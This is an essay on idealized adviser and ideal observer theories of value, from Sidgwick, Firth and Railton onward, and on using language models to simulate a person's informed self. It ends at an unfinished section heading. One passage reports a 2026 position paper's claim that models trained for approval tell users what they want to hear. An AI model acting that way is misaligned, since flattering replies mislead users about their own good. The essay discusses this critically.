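# Idealized adviser theories of value and the simulation of people with AI

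## The problem that idealized advisers are meant to solve

An ideal adviser theory is an account of well-being in which what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. Philosophers have worked on forms of the idea since Henry Sidgwick in 1874. The best-known form is Peter Railton's from 1986, in which the improved version of a person A is called A+. Ideal observer theories apply a similar idea to morality. In these theories, the reactions of an imagined judge fix or reveal what is morally right or good. The judge is fully informed, like the adviser, but is also impartial and is not a better version of any particular person.

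For most of their history, idealized adviser theories described advisers whom nobody could consult. Computer programs can now imitate particular people in conversation, and some writers want to build programs that advise a person by that person's own standards. Whether someone could build a passable copy of the idealized adviser and consult it is therefore now a practical question.

Idealized adviser theories are meant to solve a problem with the simplest account of value, the view that whatever a person desires is valuable to them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, argue against this view with the case of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they believe it holds water, when it holds bleach.

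### From wants to informed wants

Philosophers use "well-being" in a broader sense than clinics do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* article defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from other kinds of goodness. A gift to charity, for example, may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but may or may not be good for the donor. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, adds that philosophers of well-being want to know which things improve a life in themselves, not which things cause it to improve. Winning the lottery may improve a life, but only through what the money makes possible.

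The plainest desire theory, as set out in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and that the stronger the want, the greater the benefit. A desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing comes about, even if the person doesn't feel fulfilled or feels nothing at all.

One reason to start from what people want comes from an example of Heathwood's. Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life, so he dutifully works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He does not care about any of it and never will. Many people judge that this did Henry no good, and anyone who agrees has a reason to think that a person's good must connect somehow with what that person wants, likes or cares about. Theories that require this connection are called subjective, while objective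 theories allow that at least some things benefit people whether or not they care about them. Economists took up desires for a different reason: choices seem to reveal desires, while pleasure is hard to measure.

In the bleach case, the drinker wants what is in the glass and gets it, but nobody would call this a benefit. Most desire theorists can explain why, because they count only what people want for its own sake, and the drinker wants this glass only as a means to quenching thirst. The thirst goes unquenched, so on this restricted theory the drinker gains nothing. The bleach case alone therefore gives little reason to move beyond the restricted theory.

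Heathwood gives a harder case. Someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. They want the pie for its own sake, so the restriction does not help. Ignorance can also hide a good. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a person who would love pineapple on tasting it but currently has no desire to try it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weightier example, a young monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. When offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he wants, but it seems possible that life as a gardener would have been better for him.

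The usual repair is to idealize the person, which means imagining them changed in some way and asking what they would then want. On the informed desire theory, what is good for people is what they would want if they knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts. Sobel calls this type of theory a full information account, and includes among the facts what each option would be like. Because the facts must be non-evaluative, the idealized monk may know about soil, weather, sore backs and the pleasure of a good crop, but not that gardening is the better life for him. If he knew that, the theory would be using a fact about his good to explain what his good is, a mistake Heathwood calls "closet objectivism".

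Once theorists begin to correct desires they find it hard to stop. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a slippery slope: desire accounts look plausible only if they leave out mistaken desires, and whoever starts to specify which desires are mistaken comes under pressure to end with the desires of an idealized self. (The paper's term for that self is "ideal observer", which here means only the impartial moral judge.)

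Heathwood would rather not idealize at all. He argues in both works that eating the pie is good in itself for the person who craves it, but bad for them all things considered, because it frustrates many of their other desires, such as the desire not to be sick. The same goes for the bleach, and neither explanation requires an idealized person. This is a good reply for cases where people want something that is bad for them. In the pineapple and monk cases, the person has no present desire to weigh, so the reply would have to count desires they would acquire along the way, and the theorist would need to know what those would be. That depends on how the person would respond to better acquaintance with the option, which is much the same question that idealization raises.

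A fully informed version of a person can have different needs from the actual person, so what it wants for itself is not always a good guide to what is good for the actual person. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would do well to look up the session times. Their fully informed counterpart has no desire to look them up, because it already knows when the film starts. Several philosophers therefore treat the idealized self as an adviser and ask what it would want its actual, uninformed self to want or do, rather than what it wants for itself.

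### Making something good, or only indicating it

Suppose the informed version of the drinker would advise leaving the glass alone. We could treat the advice as evidence that drinking is bad for the drinker, since the adviser knows about the bleach, but drinking would be bad whatever the adviser thought. On the other reading, drinking is bad for the drinker because their informed self would want them not to do it. In Sobel's terms, an attitude tracks value if it indicates what is already good, and grounds value if it makes something good. A subjective theory of well-being, as he defines it, is committed to grounding.

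An auction involves both relations. When the hammer falls at £4,000, that becomes the price, whereas the £3,800 the appraiser wrote in the catalogue was an estimate of it.

Philosophers who agree about the bleach can disagree about whether a person's informed desires make things good for them or are only evidence of what is good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire account should use only the desires that people actually have. On this view, if someone would want a thing only after being informed, giving it to them now satisfies none of their desires, and a theory that still counts it as a benefit is really an objective theory that uses hypothetical desires as evidence. David Enoch argued in 2005 that theorists have a good reason to idealize only if they take idealized desires to track what is good. Sobel replies that theorists who think these desires make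 things good also have a good reason to idealize.

Whether an adviser's verdict grounds or tracks the good determines what counts as an error in simulating that adviser. Suppose a program is meant to predict what the informed drinker or the informed monk would advise. If the adviser's verdict grounds the good, it determines what is good for the person, and the program only estimates it. The program is then wrong whenever its output differs from what the person's informed self would have wanted, even if everyone finds the output wise. If nothing about the monk, or about the way of idealizing him, settles whether his informed self would favour the garden or the kitchen, then on a grounding theory neither is better for him than the other, and a program that confidently names the garden reports a verdict that does not exist.

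If the verdict only tracks the monk's good, the adviser is an appraiser too, though an unusually well-placed one, and the program is estimating the appraiser's estimate. The program could then report the adviser's verdict perfectly and still be wrong about the monk's good, because the adviser was wrong. Luck or other evidence could also lead it to the right answer about the monk's good even if it misreported the adviser.

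Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that a theory defining what is of value to a person must give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, while a technique for finding out what is of value need only be reasonably accurate. An argument that refutes the definition may therefore leave the technique usable. The technique they have in mind is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for setting the goals of a very powerful machine. Their requirement for definitions is probably a little too strict. A person's good may be vague, just as there may be no fact about exactly how many grains make a heap, and a correct theory would then be vague in the same places. But a definition that gives no answer about the monk's whole choice of life has a worse problem than vagueness in borderline cases. A technique that gives no answer there may still be worth having for the cases in which it works,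 provided that its user can tell which those are.

### Predicting a person, and predicting an improved one

Language models make all this more than a thought experiment. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word or part of one). Developers make one by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model predicts well across an enormous body of writing. To produce an answer, the model chooses a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats.

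Lang (2025) explains in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that commercial models go through two more steps. Developers train the model further using people's feedback on its answers. They also add a system prompt, a standing instruction about role and tone that applies to every conversation. Lang compares the resulting model, which has few lasting commitments beyond those given by its training and instructions, to a freelance writer.

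That pliability makes imitation possible. The easier method is prompting, in which the user gives the model a description of a person, or a transcript of an interview with them, and asks for the answer that person would give. Fine-tuning takes more work, because it means training the model further on a chosen body of text, which changes its internal numbers so that its answers move closer to one person's opinions and manner. Researchers did this with the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and called the result DigiDan. Few people leave as much writing as Dennett did, and for everyone else Lang considers questionnaires, interviews, traces of online behaviour and readings from wearable devices. A model that answers as one real person based on such data is often called a digital twin.

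But an exact copy of the drinker would be useless as an adviser. As Yudkowsky points out in a comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, an accurate model of this person predicts that they will drink the bleach. He proposes separating the part of the model that represents what the person ultimately values from the part that represents what they believe about the world, replacing the beliefs with true ones, and running the model again. The corrected model predicts that the person, who values water and now knows the glass holds bleach, will not drink it.

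A language model has no obvious place to make that cut. Its user can instead write into the prompt that the glass holds bleach, and the model will then almost certainly predict that the person refuses it. This is only a small success, because nearly everybody refuses bleach, and a model with no information about this drinker would give the same answer.

Predicting what the monk would choose if he understood a gardener's life is a real test for a model, because it has to combine facts about gardening with something particular to him, and nobody has ever watched him respond to anything of the kind. It also matters whether we specify the improved monk by his features, as a man who knows everything relevant, or by a route, such as a year in the garden followed by a month of thinking it over. Muehlhauser and crazy88 use the word "extrapolation" only for a version of the person reached by this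 sort of route from the person as they are. Either way, the prediction is hard to check because we never get to observe the fully informed monk, whereas we can check a prediction about the actual drinker by waiting to see if they drink.

A program might aim at other improved selves that are easy to confuse with the ideal adviser. Lang imagines a personal advice program that holds two models of its user, a duplicate of the present user and a projection of the self the user aspires to be. When the user asks whether to eat a generous host's meat dish, the program compares the two models and looks for the reply most likely to narrow the gap between them. This aspirational self differs from A+ because whom people wish to become depends on what they now know and admire. The monk, for example, might well aspire to be a better monk.

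Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models are useful because developers taught them to give people what they want. They think this works well when users can judge success immediately, but badly for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what is good for them. They call on companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at the user's long-term well-being, without being paternalistic, instead of at approval of the next reply. Such a mode would need a standard for what is good for the user. An ideal adviser theory is an obvious candidate because it takes that standard from the user rather than the company.

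The theory has offered little guidance for people's actual choices, though. Sobel reports a common complaint against full information accounts, that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized agent would want. A machine might change that if it had a detailed record of one person and far more information about the world than that person has. The monk could describe himself to such a program and get an answer within seconds, perhaps in a voice close to his own. Would that answer predict what his informed self would want for him well enough that he should give it weight against his own wish to stay?

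## Ideal observers and moral judgment, from 1952

A program that advises the monk has to predict the verdict of a judge far better informed than anyone alive. Philosophers who define morality by the reactions of an ideal observer have faced a similar difficulty since the 1950s. The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave their theory its best-known modern form in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He argued that calling an act right means claiming that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Later writers usually take the reaction to be some form of approval.

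*Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (Harman, 1986) compares ideal observer theories to a familiar account of colour. On that account, an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. It can still be red when it looks orange in yellow light or when nobody is looking at it. Similarly, an act may seem hateful to biased or uninformed people and still be right, if impartial people who knew all the facts would favour it. No such impartial people need to exist.

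The idea is older than Firth. In the 18th century, David Hume explained right and wrong by the reactions of observers, and Adam Smith described an impartial spectator whom people construct in imagination as they judge others and find others judging them. Scholars disagree about how ideal Smith's spectator is. *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer* argues that the spectator shares the fallibility of the human imagination. Firth's observer is free of that fallibility, and Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth thought any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God".

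Richard Brandt, who became one of Firth's main critics, also listed the theory's merits, which Kawall (2006) quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. The theory allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect, yet keeps feelings and sympathies central to moral thought. It also explains why people value advice from knowledgeable and impartial friends, and why they drop an opinion once they see that it rested on self-interest. Kawall adds that the theory gives morality some objectivity without any moral facts that hold independently of everyone's attitudes.

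### What each of the observer's traits is for

The traits Firth gives the ideal observer reflect what people already look for in a competent moral judge. Suppose a council plans to dam a valley, which would give a dry town reliable water but flood a family's farm.

The observer is omniscient about non-moral facts. A judge who did not know that the town could mend its leaking pipes instead might approve of the dam by mistake. The observer must know all the non-moral facts, not only the relevant ones, because on Firth's theory a fact is relevant to whether the dam is right only if knowing it would affect an ideal observer's reaction. Defining the observer by its knowledge of relevant facts would therefore be circular.

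The facts must be non-moral for the same reason that the informed monk must not know in advance which life is better for him. Harman raises the question from Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love good actions because they are good or the actions are good because the gods love them. An ideal observer theorist has to give the second kind of answer, so the observer must approve of the dam for some reason other than its rightness, such as the relief it brings to the town.

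Firth also requires the observer to be "omnipercipient", meaning it imagines every fact and consequence as vividly as if it were perceiving them. Most people can easily picture one family leaving its farmhouse for the last time but struggle to picture four thousand households carrying water, so they may know about both and be moved only by the family.

A disinterested observer has no interest that depends on which particular individuals gain or lose. This disqualifies the farmer's cousin and anyone who owns shares in the water company. The observer may still want something general, such as for people not to lose their homes.

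A judge with nothing at stake might still approve of the dam out of dislike for the farmer. Firth therefore makes the observer dispassionate, meaning it has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such, like jealousy or personal hatred. Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that the observer whose reactions settle moral questions must be passionate, since passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. This is a fair objection to a judge with no feelings at all, but Firth's observer lacks only personal attachments and grudges.

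Consistency requires the observer to react to the same act in the same way every time. Without this trait, the dam could be right on Monday and wrong on Thursday even though nothing in the valley had changed.

Firth's last requirement, that the observer be normal in all other respects, supplies the human feeling that the other traits leave out. Without it, a being could know and vividly imagine every fact, have no stake in the outcome, hold no grudges, be consistent, and still not care whether families lose their homes or towns run out of water. A normal person minds when others suffer, and so has some reaction to the dam once they know the facts.

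### One observer for everyone

An ideal adviser judges only what is good for one person. The farmer's adviser might want the farmer to keep the valley, while the adviser to a parent in the town might want that parent to have water. Both advisers can be correct, because what is good for the farmer may be bad for the parent.

Whether the council would act rightly in building the dam depends on the ideal observer's reactions, not on either adviser's verdict. The ideal observer's standpoint is the same whoever asks, so the farmer, the parent and a stranger who argue about whether the dam is right are all making claims about the same reactions. Advisers can therefore be expected to differ, but it would be a serious problem for the theory if two ideal observers did.

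### Could two ideal observers disagree?

Brandt pressed this problem in 1955, objecting that two observers could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently to the same act. Normal people grow up in different societies, and their upbringing affects what they feel even when they agree about the facts.

Brandt needs two observers who judge the same act in the same setting differently. Variation in custom is not enough to establish such a disagreement. Ben-Moshe cites Smith's remark that a degree of politeness highly esteemed in Russia would pass for rudeness at the French court. A well-informed observer could approve of Russian manners in Russia and French manners in France without conflict.

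Brandt's own fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona offers a better candidate. He reported that Hopi children kept captive birds as toys and handled them so roughly that the birds often died, and that adults did not object. He could find no difference between their beliefs and his about whether birds feel pain. If he was right, an observer raised as a typical Hopi of the time and one raised as Brandt was might know all the same facts and still react differently to the game. The difference might still vanish if both imagined the birds' pain as vividly as Firth requires, but fieldwork could not test this.

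Impartiality can remove some disagreements, depending on how strictly we define it. Ben-Moshe considers a judge who applies the standards of a slaveholding society fairly but takes only other slaveholders into account. On his reading of Smith, a fully impartial spectator must take into account everyone the act affects, and so would condemn slavery. Firth's requirement of disinterestedness is weaker. It excludes interests tied to particular individuals, but someone can prefer one race to another without having any particular individual in mind. Only the requirements that the observer have a vivid imagination and be normal could then rule out a racist observer.

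If "normal" means typical, the observer's verdict depends on which society the observer is typical of, and a typical member of a slaveholding society may feel little for slaves. If it means decent or fair-minded, the definition of moral rightness is circular because it relies on a moral idea. Requiring normality helps most where nearly all people react alike, as they perhaps do to torture for amusement. It helps much less with the dam, where people who feel for both sides can still disagree about how much a family's attachment to its land should count.

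Firth replied to Brandt in the same volume of the journal. In that exchange, Brandt was content with an observer fully informed about the case, while Firth still required omniscience. Firth's analysis also allows him to remain an absolutist if some ideal observers would disagree, because an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every one would condemn it. If one would approve of the children's game and another would condemn it, the game is neither right nor wrong, and this holds for everybody, whatever their upbringing.

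The reply is consistent, but if such clashes are common, it implies that a large share of ordinary moral claims are false. A relativist can avoid this result by saying that each speaker's claims are only about observers with that speaker's upbringing. But then a Hopi adult who called the game harmless and a visitor who called it wrong would not be contradicting each other, although they surely think they are. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth by arguing that his theory can account for genuine disagreement because it is absolutist.

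Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, took an intermediate position in 1984. If all ideal observers would agree about some moral issues but not others, the theory supports a view between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. This seems to be the most that anyone can claim at present. Whether normal people would come to agree once fully informed is a question about human psychology, which we can't answer from Firth's list of traits.

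### Hare's archangel

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to secure agreement in another way. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he described an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses such as partiality to itself. The archangel considers what it would be like to be each person the dam affects, with that person's preferences. Hare argued that anyone who fully grasps this acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen if they were in that person's place. The archangel then weighs all these preferences and prescribes whatever satisfies them best overall, so its verdict is utilitarian.

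Upbringing does not affect this calculation, so Hare expected all archangels to reach the same answer. He got that result by specifying how the archangel combines preferences, whereas Firth let the observer's reaction depend on normal human feeling. Anyone who thinks the farmer has a right to the land, not just a strong preference for keeping it, will reject Hare's method of combining preferences. Kawall counts the archangel as an ideal observer, although Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptions, not descriptions of anyone's reactions.

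Hare thought people should usually follow sound general principles, such as keeping promises, because they lack the time and information to reason like archangels and easily persuade themselves that a convenient exception is justified. He thought they should use the archangel's method, as best they can, when they have time to choose or revise those principles.

### How can limited people know the verdict?

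An omniscient judge may seem useless to people who are not omniscient. Kawall finds this objection in Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's 1994 discussion of Hume, which presents it as a concern that shaped Hume's theory. According to the objection, nobody can take up the observer's standpoint or anticipate its reactions, because those reactions may depend on subtle and distant effects that no human knows about. People who sincerely tried to work out the observer's verdict would therefore reach different answers and be left without a common standard. Linda Zagzebski adds that imagining being omniscient is hard, and imagining how one would then respond is harder.

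Part of Kawall's answer is that a definition of rightness is not a method for making decisions. Firth's analysis does not require the councillors to imagine themselves omniscient. They can use any methods that uncover facts and expose bias, including talking with people who notice prejudices they miss in themselves. They may not need to think about the observer at all. In Kawall's example, a father runs into a burning house to save his child, and the observer can approve of this even though the father never asks whether it would.

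The example also bears on Harman's worry that wanting to please a spectator is too "outer directed" to be a moral motive, since the father wants to save his child, not to win approval. But Harman points out that good people tend to do what impartial spectators would favour, and that this cannot be a mere coincidence. The 18th-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson's explanation was that benevolence moves both the agent to act and the spectator to approve. Harman thinks general benevolence is too weak a motive to explain how strongly people feel about murder or broken promises.

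Kawall also argues that people can predict a reaction without sharing the standpoint behind it, just as we can learn how bats will behave without being able to echolocate. To count as knowledge, a prediction has to come from a reliable method, but it doesn't have to be certain, since most philosophers of knowledge have given up that requirement. Kawall thinks that decent, well-informed people are reliable about most everyday cases.

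An observer that knows everything might in principle respond to facts that no one would think of. Kawall imagines one whose view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but says we have no reason to take this possibility seriously. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless, knew a great deal about poverty, and nothing suggests that she took the movements of comets into account in her moral judgments. Kawall infers that a virtuous observer would ignore such things too.

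He is persuasive about comets, but the case for reliability in general is weaker. Zoologists can watch bats and correct their predictions, but nobody has compared a prediction about an ideal observer with the observer's actual reaction. Predicting that it would condemn torture is as weak a test as predicting that an informed drinker would refuse bleach. Day's life is evidence of how more knowledge than usual affects a good person, but an ideal observer would have complete knowledge, which is far more. Kawall suggests defining the observer as virtuous, which makes its reactions easier to predict, but he acknowledges that this requires an independent account of the virtues.

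Ben-Moshe doubts some of Kawall's solutions and prefers a less ideal observer, defined by conditions that people can construct from their shared experience. Kawall argues against one standard of this kind, the "general point of view" that Sayre-McCord attributes to Hume, from which people judge a character by its usual effects on those close to the person. If judges need to know the person's real motives, they often cannot take up this point of view either. If they may rely on appearances, a good liar can fool them, so their verdict deserves little authority.

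Some facts will remain hidden, which is part of the appeal of later proposals for an artificial moral adviser modelled on the ideal observer. Kawall deals with such cases by distinguishing right acts from justified ones. Suppose the council commissions competent surveys and builds the dam, which then collapses because of a fault that no survey could have detected. The observer, knowing about the fault, would not have approved of building there. It could still recognise that the councillors were justified, given what they could know, and that they do not deserve blame. The distinction is fair to the councillors, but it would not have helped them choose the site, because they could not have discovered the fault that made building there wrong.

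## Ideal advisers and a person's own good, 1874 to 1989

The dam may be bad for the farmer even if every ideal observer would approve of it. Long before Firth described his observer, philosophers had begun to explain what is good for a particular person in terms of that person's informed desires. The English philosopher Sidgwick made the earliest well-known attempt in *Methods of Ethics*, which was first published in 1874 and had reached its seventh edition by 1907.

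Sidgwick starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire, and objects that people also desire things they know to be bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. He thinks the drinker foresees the headache but does not feel it in advance, so the forecast has too little effect on the desire. People also desire things that disappoint them once they have them. He concludes that desire shows only what appears good, and that we should ask what someone would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having the thing.

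Something may turn out just as a person expected and still have bad consequences, so the person must foresee those too. Sidgwick then notes that some conduct changes what people want. Someone may sink into the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it, but the lack of regret does not prove that they chose well. In his final formula, a person's good on the whole is what they would want now if they could accurately foresee, and fully realise in imagination, the consequences of every course open to them. They would then see the better life they were about to give up, and their later contentment as a pig would not determine whether they had chosen well. The formula gives less protection to someone whose wants have already gone wrong.

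Sidgwick found this definition intelligible and noted that it relies only on facts, actual or hypothetical, and not on any judgment of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that the desire for one's own good carries an implicit command of reason. He therefore defined that good as what people would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they had only their own existence to consider. Most later theorists adopted the purely factual definition instead.

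### Plans, preferences and therapy

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. A plan is rational for someone if it passes certain tests of rational choice, such as using effective means, and if the person, knowing the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences, would choose it over the other plans that pass. That plan determines the person's good, and particular things are good for the person according to their place in it. Whether a cook's job would be good for the monk would then depend on the rest of the life he would plan around it.

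Rawls imagined a man clever enough to earn his living by solving hard mathematical problems, whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. He accepted the odd consequence that counting grass is good for this man if his rational plan centres on it.

The economist John Harsanyi needed a measure of individual good that he could add up across a society. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition is useful because a person in a rage can know the facts, reason quickly and still choose badly. Harsanyi also left sadism, envy and malice out of the social sum, but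 he did so on moral grounds, which leaves open whether satisfying such desires is good for the people who have them.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt, who had earlier criticized Firth, called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy". In this procedure, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at the right moments, without anyone using praise, rewards or value-laden words to influence them. Brandt drew on the psychology of learning to predict which desires would fade. For example, someone who has dreaded all dogs since one bit them at the age of four might lose the dread by thinking often enough about how few dogs bite.

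Brandt's procedure uses only the information that the science of the day and public evidence support, which is far less than omniscience. This limit makes his version the one a psychologist could come closest to trying on a patient. It also means that a want counts as rational if it was implanted so early and so deeply that no information shifts it.

### The film times and the move to advice

All these theorists imagine an improved version of a person and then consult that version's desires. If we consult what the improved person wants for themselves, the improvement can remove the need we were asking about. In Muehlhauser and crazy88's example, a film-goer's informed self has no wish to look up the session times because they already know them. The simple version of the theory then implies that looking up the times does the actual film-goer no good, although they may well miss the beginning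 if they don't.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name popularized by a 1978 paper by Robert Shope. Suikkanen (2019), in *The advice models of happiness*, describes how it affects theories on which people are happy if they would judge, on reflection, that their lives were going to plan. Fred Feldman's counterexample is a spontaneous person who never makes plans. If someone forced this person to draw up a plan and compare their life with it, they would probably judge that things were going badly, because they had never intended to live so reflectively. Their actual life, without this exercise, may be a happy one.

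New abilities cause the same problem as new knowledge. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving a difficult theorem. The informed self may long to work on another hard problem, but that longing has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

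Treating the informed self as an adviser solves this problem, because the film-goer's informed self knows that the film-goer doesn't know when the film starts, and so wants them to look it up. Suikkanen credits Michael Smith with explaining why this works, in a 1995 discussion of reasons for action. The idealized self only evaluates the actual person's situation. Idealizing the evaluator doesn't change that situation, so the film-goer still doesn't know the start time and still needs to look it up.

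But an adviser needs some basis for its advice. Shemmer points out that if John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals and nothing about the neighbour's good. An informed self might want leisure for itself and hard work for its actual counterpart, and we would not conclude that hard work was good for the counterpart. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who wants the other person's well-being, which the theory set out to define.

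### Railton's theory

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, put the advice question at the centre of a theory of non-moral value, by which he meant what is desirable for someone or good for them. He wanted to show that such value could be a natural fact that helps to explain what people do and how they fare. It must exist whether or not anyone believes in it or has reason to, which he calls independence, and people must be able to interact with it in ways that shape their thoughts and actions, which he calls feedback.

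Railton begins with subjective interests, which are a person's wants, conscious or not. He compares them to sweetness. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the taster and the surroundings, and similarly, a thing attracts someone because of facts about the thing, the person and the circumstances. He calls such a set of facts the reduction basis. A want therefore has an objective explanation, but the wanted thing may still not be good for the person, because the want may come from ignorance or confusion.

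Railton then imagines giving a person A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about A's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, and about the relevant laws of nature. The result is A+, who also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. A+ says what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Whatever A+ names is an objectified interest of A's. It too has a reduction basis, the facts about A and A's situation that A+ would combine with his general knowledge to reach his answer.

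Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves the familiarity of a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which is hard to detect by introspection. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make the upset stomach and dehydration worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie better and even ease his homesickness. Even taking into account how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, Lonnie-Plus might well want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want them, or at least to act as though he did.

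Railton says the reduction basis makes it true that Lonnie has an interest in the fluids. This basis includes Lonnie's dehydration, his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, and the effects and availability of various drinks. Railton calls the interest that these facts give Lonnie an "objective interest". This interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would give the advice he gives, so the fluids are not good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are.

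Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An expert who knew all the physics might estimate a one-in-five chance that a lump of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The laws of physics make the chance one in five, and the expert's estimate only matches it.

A+'s answer therefore looks more like the appraiser's figure than the auctioneer's hammer, since it tracks the person's good. The comparison is inexact because a physicist can describe uranium without mentioning experts, whereas Railton identifies the facts in the reduction basis by asking which ones A+ would use. The fluids are good for Lonnie because of certain facts, not because of A+, but nobody has yet said what those facts have in common, except that they would lead Lonnie-Plus to want fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

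Railton's wording also partly addresses Shemmer's worry about the adviser's motives. A+ considers what he would want if he were in A's position, so the ordinary concern people have for themselves can take the place of benevolence. But if a person cares little about their own future, their adviser may care little about it too.

In Railton's finished theory, something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests. A+'s views also provide a ranking, so we can say how close A's actual wants come to what is best for A. Several options may tie for best, which Railton thinks makes a person's good plural but not problematic. Like Rawls, he accepts that the results may be unattractive. Some people may, because of their makeup, need things others find repulsive, and he would rather call those things morally bad or ugly than deny that they could be good for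 anyone.

### How Lonnie might find out for himself

Railton's feedback requirement rules out any theory on which people must be omniscient before they can learn what is good for them, so he continues the story by having Lonnie learn from experience. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still wanting something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and buys two bottles, and within hours his mood improves. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help. Railton uses the term "wants/interests mechanism" for this process, in which people tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfying results.

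He adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but wants clear fluids from the start. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad feels better because his wants matched his interests more closely.

This means observation can partly test predictions about a person's good, which was not true of predictions about Firth's observer. Nobody can interview Lonnie-Plus, but anyone can see whether Lonnie feels better the next morning. Feeling better is only a sign that his interests have been met, because Railton expects satisfaction to accompany meeting them but doesn't think it is guaranteed. The mechanism also works best where results come quickly and people can try again. Railton thinks it far from rare for someone to live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. The monk could easily be one of these people,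 since he has never had a day's gardening to learn from.

Railton predicts from the mechanism, among other things, that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, though he doesn't claim to know that these predictions are correct. Anyone who offers a machine as an adviser has to explain why it would be an exception. The case for an exception is probably strongest when the person has had little experience relevant to the choice and the machine has information about many people who have had that experience.

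### Three cautions about A+

Railton's footnotes contain three cautions that are important for simulating A+. The first is that informing people may change the interests we want to measure. When A+ considers what he would want in A's place, he may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his improved condition. A wine expert, for example, may find it hard to recommend a cheap, sweet wine to a beginner. Railton notes that even surveys of ordinary preferences have this difficulty, since reflecting on a preference can change it, and he says we need a theory of such disturbances.

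A simulation would not disturb the actual Lonnie, since nobody would have to tell him anything. But the program would still have to represent an informed Lonnie and separate what he wants for the actual Lonnie from tastes he acquired only by becoming informed.

Railton's second caution is that A+ may not have definite wants at all. He observes that we often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we could work out A+'s desires by extrapolating one step at a time. This works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

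The third caution is that a sufficiently good theory might make A+ unnecessary. Railton observes that people with sharply different desires, about careers for example, usually have different beliefs too, and that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If we had a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, we could combine it with facts about A to calculate what A would want under full information, without having to imagine A+. This again requires that the description of A+ settle everything A+ believes, a condition Railton calls big.

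A language model is far from being such a theory, but training on many people's writing gives it a rough record of which wants go with which beliefs. If Railton is right, a program could take in facts about Lonnie and output the want directly, without playing the part of a wiser Lonnie.

Railton's theory depends on how one person's desires would change if that person's beliefs changed, but a pattern across many people may have other causes. People who know a lot about gardening mostly like gardening, but many of them learned about it because they already liked it. A program that had picked up only the pattern might wrongly predict that a year of gardening lessons would make the monk want to leave. No collection of writing includes a fully informed author either, so the program would have to extend the pattern well beyond the people it came from.

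### Lewis's version

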